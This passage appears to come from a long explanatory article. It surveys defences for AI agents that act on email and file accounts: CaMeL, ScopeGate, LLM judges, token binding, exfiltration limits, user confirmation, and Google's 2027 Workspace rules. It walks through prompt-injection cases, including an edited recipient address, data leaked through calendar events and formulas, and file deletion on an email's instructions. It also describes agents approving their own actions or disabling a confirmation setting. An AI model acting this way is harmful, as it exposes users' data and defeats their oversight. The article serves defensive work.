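3. Finding the address in the notes requires some understanding of language. The interpreter passes the notes to a second, quarantined model. This model has no tools and can only return a value in the format the program asked for, here an email address.
4. The interpreter labels every value with where it came from and who may read it. A value computed from other values inherits their labels.
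5. Before each tool call, the interpreter compares the labels with a security policy. The policy might let the agent send an attachment only to an address from a source the user trusts, or to someone who can already read the file. If the call fails this check, CaMeL blocks it or asks the user.

If the invoice contains an instruction to forward the whole mailbox, the quarantined model may read it but cannot forward anything. The program was finished before the invoice was opened, and it has no forwarding step.

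If the notes file is shared, a subtler attacker might edit it to replace the accountant's address with their own. The program would then run exactly as written and send the invoice to the attacker. The labels are meant to catch this, because they show that the address came from a file an outsider could change. The design Willison proposed in 2023 splits the work between two models but has no such labels, so it would have missed this attack.

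Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark of agent tasks in simulated workplaces, banks and travel sites. It completed 77% of the tasks with what they call provable security, while the same kind of agent without the defence completed 84%. The first version of their paper had reported 67%. The net loss in the later version is about one in 12 of the tasks the ordinary agent could do:

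(84 − 77) ÷ 84 ≈ 0.083

CaMeL's models also had to process nearly three times as much text, which makes the system slower and more expensive.

The proof covers the interpreter, which enforces the program and the policies whatever the models produce. Someone still has to write good policies, because loose ones let data out and overly strict ones make the user approve so many exceptions that they stop reading the requests. The quarantined model can still return a false summary. An attacker might also learn something private from how many times the program repeats a step or whether it stops with an error, much as ZombieAgent leaked data through its choice of address.

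A harder limitation of CaMeL is that its privileged model must plan without seeing the data. It can plan for "send the invoice to my accountant" but not for "complete the tasks in my inbox", because the tasks are in the emails. Comet deleted files on instructions in an email after this kind of request, and CaMeL would protect against that by refusing much of the job.

Later designs have tried to loosen this restriction. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, let the agent choose its next step as it goes. Their software hides untrusted content from the planning model where it can, and tracks labels so that a policy can block a risky call after the model has read some of that content.

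*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Mullins and colleagues, 2026) extends the original CaMeL idea to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The planner writes out all the branches of the task in advance, such as what to do if a login page appears. The design kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models, a far larger loss than CaMeL's on AgentDojo. It also allows a new attack, in which the attacker changes what appears on the screen so that the agent takes a legitimate branch at the wrong time.

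These designs offer the strongest guarantees of any defence that acts before the tool call. They suit routine jobs with predictable steps but are least useful for the open-ended help that agent providers advertise.

### Permission for one task

The next point where a defence can act is after the model has produced a tool call but before the software carries it out. OAuth scopes apply here, but `gmail.send` doesn't restrict the recipient or the task, so the same token lets an agent reply to the user's landlord or email the user's tenancy agreement to a thief.

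A task-specific permission would fill in what the scope leaves out:

| | `gmail.send` | Permission for one task |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Send mail | Send one message |
| Recipient | Anyone | The accountant's address |
| Content | Anything | The plumber's invoice |
| Duration | Until the grant ends | One use, and it expires if unused |

Biometric Update's opinion piece *A verified user doesn't give an AI agent unlimited authority* describes an invented employee, Emily, who asks an assistant for view access to a dashboard. The software identifies her account and the exact dashboard, then shows her the request. Once she confirms, it records the agent, her account, the dashboard and the single permitted action. The receiving system accepts only one request that matches this record. If the agent asks for a different dashboard, Emily has to confirm again. The writer tested a system of this kind.

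One existing technical standard for this, Rich Authorization Requests, lets an application request permission for a particular action on a particular resource instead of a broad scope. It doesn't determine what Emily meant, though, and ordinary mail scopes are still much broader.

#### "Capability Gates Are Not Authorization"

Many developers build agents with a framework, which is ready-made software for connecting a model to tools. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, examined the public code of LangChain (with its companion LangGraph), LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which handles payments. All of them let a developer choose which tools the agent has, but by default none checks whether the agent may use the values in a call, such as an amount or an account number. A developer can add such a check, but has to know that it's missing.

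To demonstrate the gap, Mellafe Zuvic gave LangChain a fixed tool call that changed a merchant's payout account to the attacker's. LangChain carried it out against a simulated payment system. The same call failed when it went through ScopeGate, a program Mellafe Zuvic wrote for the purpose. ScopeGate asks five questions:

1. Is this tool on the operator's list?
2. Are the restricted values, such as the account, on the lists of approved values?
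3. Is any payment a valid number below the limit?
4. Does the request carry an identifier that prevents it from running twice, if the policy requires one?
5. Did every check pass? If not, or if anything caused an error, ScopeGate refuses the call.

No language model takes part in these decisions. The attacker's account wasn't on the approved list, so the wording of the malicious text made no difference.

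| Test of ScopeGate | Result |
|---|---|
| 48 prepared attempts to get around the checks | None allowed |
| 29 unauthorized calls from a model that saw why earlier ones had failed | None allowed |
| Attempts by two cheap models to pay the wrong account, 10 runs each | Both tried every time; ScopeGate refused them all |
| 10 legitimate calls | None refused |

The zeros in the first three rows are less surprising than they look, since comparing an account number with a list is simple. A failure during development is more informative because it shows that fixed rules can contain ordinary bugs, even though persuasion doesn't work on them. An earlier version of ScopeGate let through a payment whose amount was "not a number", a special value that computers use for undefined results, because that value is never greater than the limit.

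The ten legitimate calls are too few to estimate precisely how often ScopeGate would wrongly refuse one. Even with none refused, the 95% confidence interval for the rate of wrong refusals runs up to about 31%.

Mellafe Zuvic worked alone, with mocked payments, and presents ScopeGate as a way to contain attacks, not to prevent injection.

Dantuluri and Sundi report much the same gap in LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, which have no built-in way to confine an agent to its task. They also simulated 2,000 cases in which an attacker controlled a sub-agent. The sub-agent could take any of 8,100 actions when an ordinary token was passed to it unchanged, but their authorization software limited it to the work it had been given, an average of 1.5 actions. The reduction is this large because they defined the tasks narrowly, and real delegations would often be wider.

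#### Who writes the list?

An approved list works well for a merchant with one payout account, but an email assistant's users write to new people all the time. The address book could serve as the list, but some mail programs add people to it automatically after an exchange of messages, so an attacker might only have to start a polite conversation to be approved. Even with a good list, checking recipients alone wouldn't stop the agent from sending a colleague's salary to the rest of the office.

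Mellafe Zuvic requires that no part of the policy come from a language model, even indirectly, because the text that corrupts a tool call could otherwise corrupt the policy too. This is safe, but a person has to write every rule. CaMeL is less strict. It lets a model write the plan, but only from the user's own words.

Checking calls one at a time also leaves open the risk that ten permitted searches and ten permitted emails together reveal something that no single one does. Surapani and colleagues name limits on this accumulation as one of the two main gaps in the designs they reviewed.

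Google is testing a more flexible check that uses a language model to judge tool calls. Help Net Security's *Google's semantic governance policies can block an AI agent's tool call* (2026) describes a preview in which the model compares each proposed call with the user's request and with rules the company has written in plain language. In Google's example, a planning document contains hidden instructions for a finance agent to delete drafts. The model blocks the deletion because the user didn't ask for it.

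The judge is a practical attempt to implement H_a, Siu and colleagues' test of whether an action serves the user's task. It needs no list of recipients, but it is less predictable than a fixed rule. Google warns that its verdicts may vary and recommends using other controls as well. The judge also doesn't check responses that the model delivers a few words at a time. SearchLeak exploited a similar gap in Copilot.

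### Tokens that only one client can use

Two standards, DPoP and mutual TLS, bind a token to a secret key held by the application that received it. The application must prove that it has the key whenever it uses the token.

Binding tokens to keys would have helped against thefts like the one from Salesloft Drift, in which the attacker stole tokens and used them elsewhere, provided the keys weren't stored with the tokens. It gives less protection if the attacker is inside the supplier's systems. When Dantuluri and Sundi tested this on their own software, a stolen token worked if the attacker could also present the victim application's identity. In the Composio breach, the attacker ran code in the environment that executes tool calls, and might have been able to use a bound token from there.

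Binding still does nothing against prompt injection, because the connector that carries out the attacker's request holds the right key.

### Limits on what leaves the account

If the software blocks every route for sending data out, an attacker can't steal it even when the model obeys the attacker. A browser can refuse to load images from unknown sites, and OpenAI limits which web addresses its agents may open. A company can also block all outgoing connections except those on a list. Google's Agent Gateway, a checkpoint for agents' traffic on Google Cloud, does this by default, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Requires AI Agents to Access Workspace Through Approved Methods*.

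Data loss prevention (DLP) software checks the data being sent instead of its destination. It may search outgoing messages for card numbers or block the sharing of files labelled confidential. Searching for patterns is weak against an agent, which can encode or reword the data or send it in pieces. Labels are harder to get around as long as the file stays intact, but if the model copies three sentences into an email, the email may not carry the label. CaMeL's interpreter avoids this by passing a value's labels on to everything computed from it.

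The best evidence that these limits help comes from the work attackers had to do to get around them. Aim's researchers had to search Microsoft's list of permitted sites for an exception, and Radware had to rebuild its attack after OpenAI stopped ChatGPT from altering addresses. In both cases the data still got out through something the product was supposed to do. A limit therefore has to cover every route out, including shared calendars and spreadsheet formulas.

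Like the trifecta test, these controls are about data theft, so they may not stop deletion or fraud.

### What a person needs to see before approving

Asking the user before acting can stop harms that these limits miss, such as deletions and payments. It suits actions that are rare, easy to describe and hard to undo. Tom's Guide's *Claude can now send Gmail emails* reports that Anthropic's Claude asks by default before it sends or forwards Gmail messages, or shares, moves or trashes files in Drive. On Team and Enterprise plans, the account's owner decides whether members can turn off this confirmation.

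Suppose injected text leads the agent to propose a harmful action with probability p, and the user approves such a proposal with probability q. The attack then succeeds with probability:

p × q

If the user clicks "approve" every time, q is 1 and the question has no effect. q is likely to get closer to 1 the more often an agent asks, so asking about every search or page visit would probably make the important questions less useful. The two stages also aren't independent, because a proposal that looks reasonable enough to fool the model may look reasonable to the user too, which would make q higher for the attacks that get that far.

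Approval is a useful defence only if the user sees what the software is about to do, rather than the agent's description of it. In PromptArmor's attack on Claude for Excel, the user approved a visualization without seeing the formula that sent the data out. A useful confirmation for an email would show every recipient's full address, the text and the attachments. A confirmation for a web request would show the full URL, including any data in it, and one for a deletion would list the files.

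That still isn't enough for altered bank details, because the user can read the account number without knowing that it isn't the plumber's. The confirmation should also show that the agent has never paid this account before and that the number came from an email received this morning, since few users would work that out for themselves.

The approval must also come from the user and cover only what they saw. Biometric Update's author warns that a record of approval means nothing if the agent can press its own approve button. Hossen's browser agents did almost exactly this on a consent screen. For serious actions, the author recommends something the agent can't produce, such as a fingerprint or a passkey (a sign-in key stored on the user's device). The agent must also be unable to change the setting that requires approval, because in AgentForger the attacker's instruction switched it off.

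Asking the user to confirm actions doesn't prevent harms that involve no distinct action, such as a false summary. A user also can't sensibly approve each of the many pages that a research agent opens.

### Logs and revocation

A log can shorten an ongoing attack, such as a forged agent that runs every five minutes, if somebody reads the log or software raises an alarm. The company can also use it to work out whom to warn afterwards, but a log doesn't prevent the first theft.

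A log is useful only if it records that an agent made the request, which user it acted for, what values the request contained, and who approved it. Biometric Update describes the alternative, in which the agent uses an administrator's account and the log records neither the user nor her request. Even a complete log may not show which text caused an action.

Revoking the agent's grant at Google or Microsoft stops it from using the account, but doesn't undo the copying of data or remove access the attacker set up separately. Short-lived permissions are a useful backup because they expire even if nobody notices the attack.

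### Google's rules from February 2027

Google is combining several of these defences in new rules for agents that connect to Workspace. *Simplifying agent access while keeping organizations in control* (24 November 2026) introduced general access to two Google-managed connections: a set of MCP servers for Gmail, Drive, Docs, Sheets, Slides, Calendar, Chat and Tasks, and a command-line tool for agents that run in a terminal or on the user's own machine. Google says that both have built-in user confirmations, audit logs and administrator controls.

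A new addendum to Google's terms requires agents to use one of these connections instead of calling the ordinary APIs directly. Technical enforcement starts on 1 February 2027, according to Help Net Security's *Google mandates MCP or CLI access for Workspace AI agents*. Conventional applications can still use the ordinary APIs. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Google said it built those APIs for applications "where a valid OAuth token implied user intent". That assumption fails when a stranger's email can cause an agent to make a request.

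The main changes for security are these:

- **Separate identities.** An outside agent needs its own OAuth client ID, so administrators can tell its requests from those of an ordinary application. Google had already listed agent identities among the controls for its own agent builder in *New enterprise security controls for Workspace Studio enable expanded collaboration use cases* (2026).
- **Confirmation.** Help Net Security lists sending email, changing who can see a Drive file and making bulk edits as actions that need the user's approval.
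- **Checks on data.** The servers apply the organization's DLP policies and classification labels to agents' requests.
- **Logs and revocation.** Administrators can review what agents have done and withdraw their access. Google plans to give users similar tools.

Press reports differ about how automatic the confirmations are. Help Net Security writes that the servers and the command-line tool enforce them. Mynavi News' *Google Workspace、AIエージェントの管理を強化 Gmail送信やファイル共有に事前承認* (2026) says that they depend on policies set by the organization's administrators, for example for mail to people outside the organization. If the second description is right, a company with a careless policy will get much less protection.

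The most valuable change is probably that Google can enforce checks on its own servers, which the attacker's text doesn't control. Until now, users who wanted the agent to ask before sending mail mostly depended on the agent's provider to build that check and keep it working. The confirmation's usefulness still depends on where it appears and what it shows, and it adds little if it appears inside an agent that can press the button itself.

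The rules don't narrow the agent's access much. According to Google's documentation from the preview period, the MCP servers inherit the user's permissions. Google plans to let administrators and users block agents from particular emails, files and folders, which would help protect medical correspondence stored alongside receipts. It also plans to add permissions that expire after a set time later.

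For now, missing features provide some protection. Smith (2026) reports in *Google Will Make AI Agents Use Its Workspace MCP Servers* that the generally available Gmail server can read mail and create drafts but can't send anything, and that only approved partners get the sending tools. The public Drive server can't share files. But the Calendar server can create events, and the Sheets server can write formulas. Attackers have used both events and formulas to get data out of other assistants, and the examples of actions that need confirmation don't include creating a single event or writing a single formula.

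Enforcement is also weaker than the word "must" suggests. Gerke reports in *Google zieht die Zügel an* that agents that keep using the ordinary APIs will be limited to the free tier's quotas, whatever plan their developer pays for. The quota alone won't cut them off, though Smith adds that Google can restrict or suspend agents that break the terms. Classification starts with developers declaring that their application is an agent. Honest companies will presumably do so, but an attacker who tricks someone into approving a malicious application has no reason to.

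A thief with a copied token could perhaps still use the ordinary APIs within the quota, which might be plenty for one mailbox. A browser agent that uses Gmail's web page also bypasses the MCP servers, so these checks wouldn't cover its actions.

### The defences and their gaps

| Defence | Stage it affects | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Filters | Text arrives | New wording gets through |
| Training | Model reads the text | A low success rate, with no guarantee against attackers who adapt |
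| CaMeL and related designs | Agent plans its actions | False summaries, poor policies and leaks through the program's behaviour; open-ended tasks don't fit |
| Task-specific permission | Agent makes a tool call | Harm within the permitted task, and mistakes in the list |
| Language model as judge | Agent makes a tool call | Verdicts vary, and some responses go unchecked |
| Client-bound tokens | Thief uses a copied token | All prompt injection; thieves inside the supplier's systems |
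| Limits on outgoing data | Data leaves the account | Overlooked routes, deletion and fraud |
| Human confirmation | Just before a sensitive action | Careless approval, incomplete descriptions, and harms that trigger no question |
| Logging | After an action | The first theft, and attacks nobody looks for |
| Revocation | After discovery | Data already copied, and access the attacker set up separately |
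| Google's 2027 rules | Tool calls to Workspace, and afterwards | Undeclared agents, browser agents, and actions that need no confirmation |
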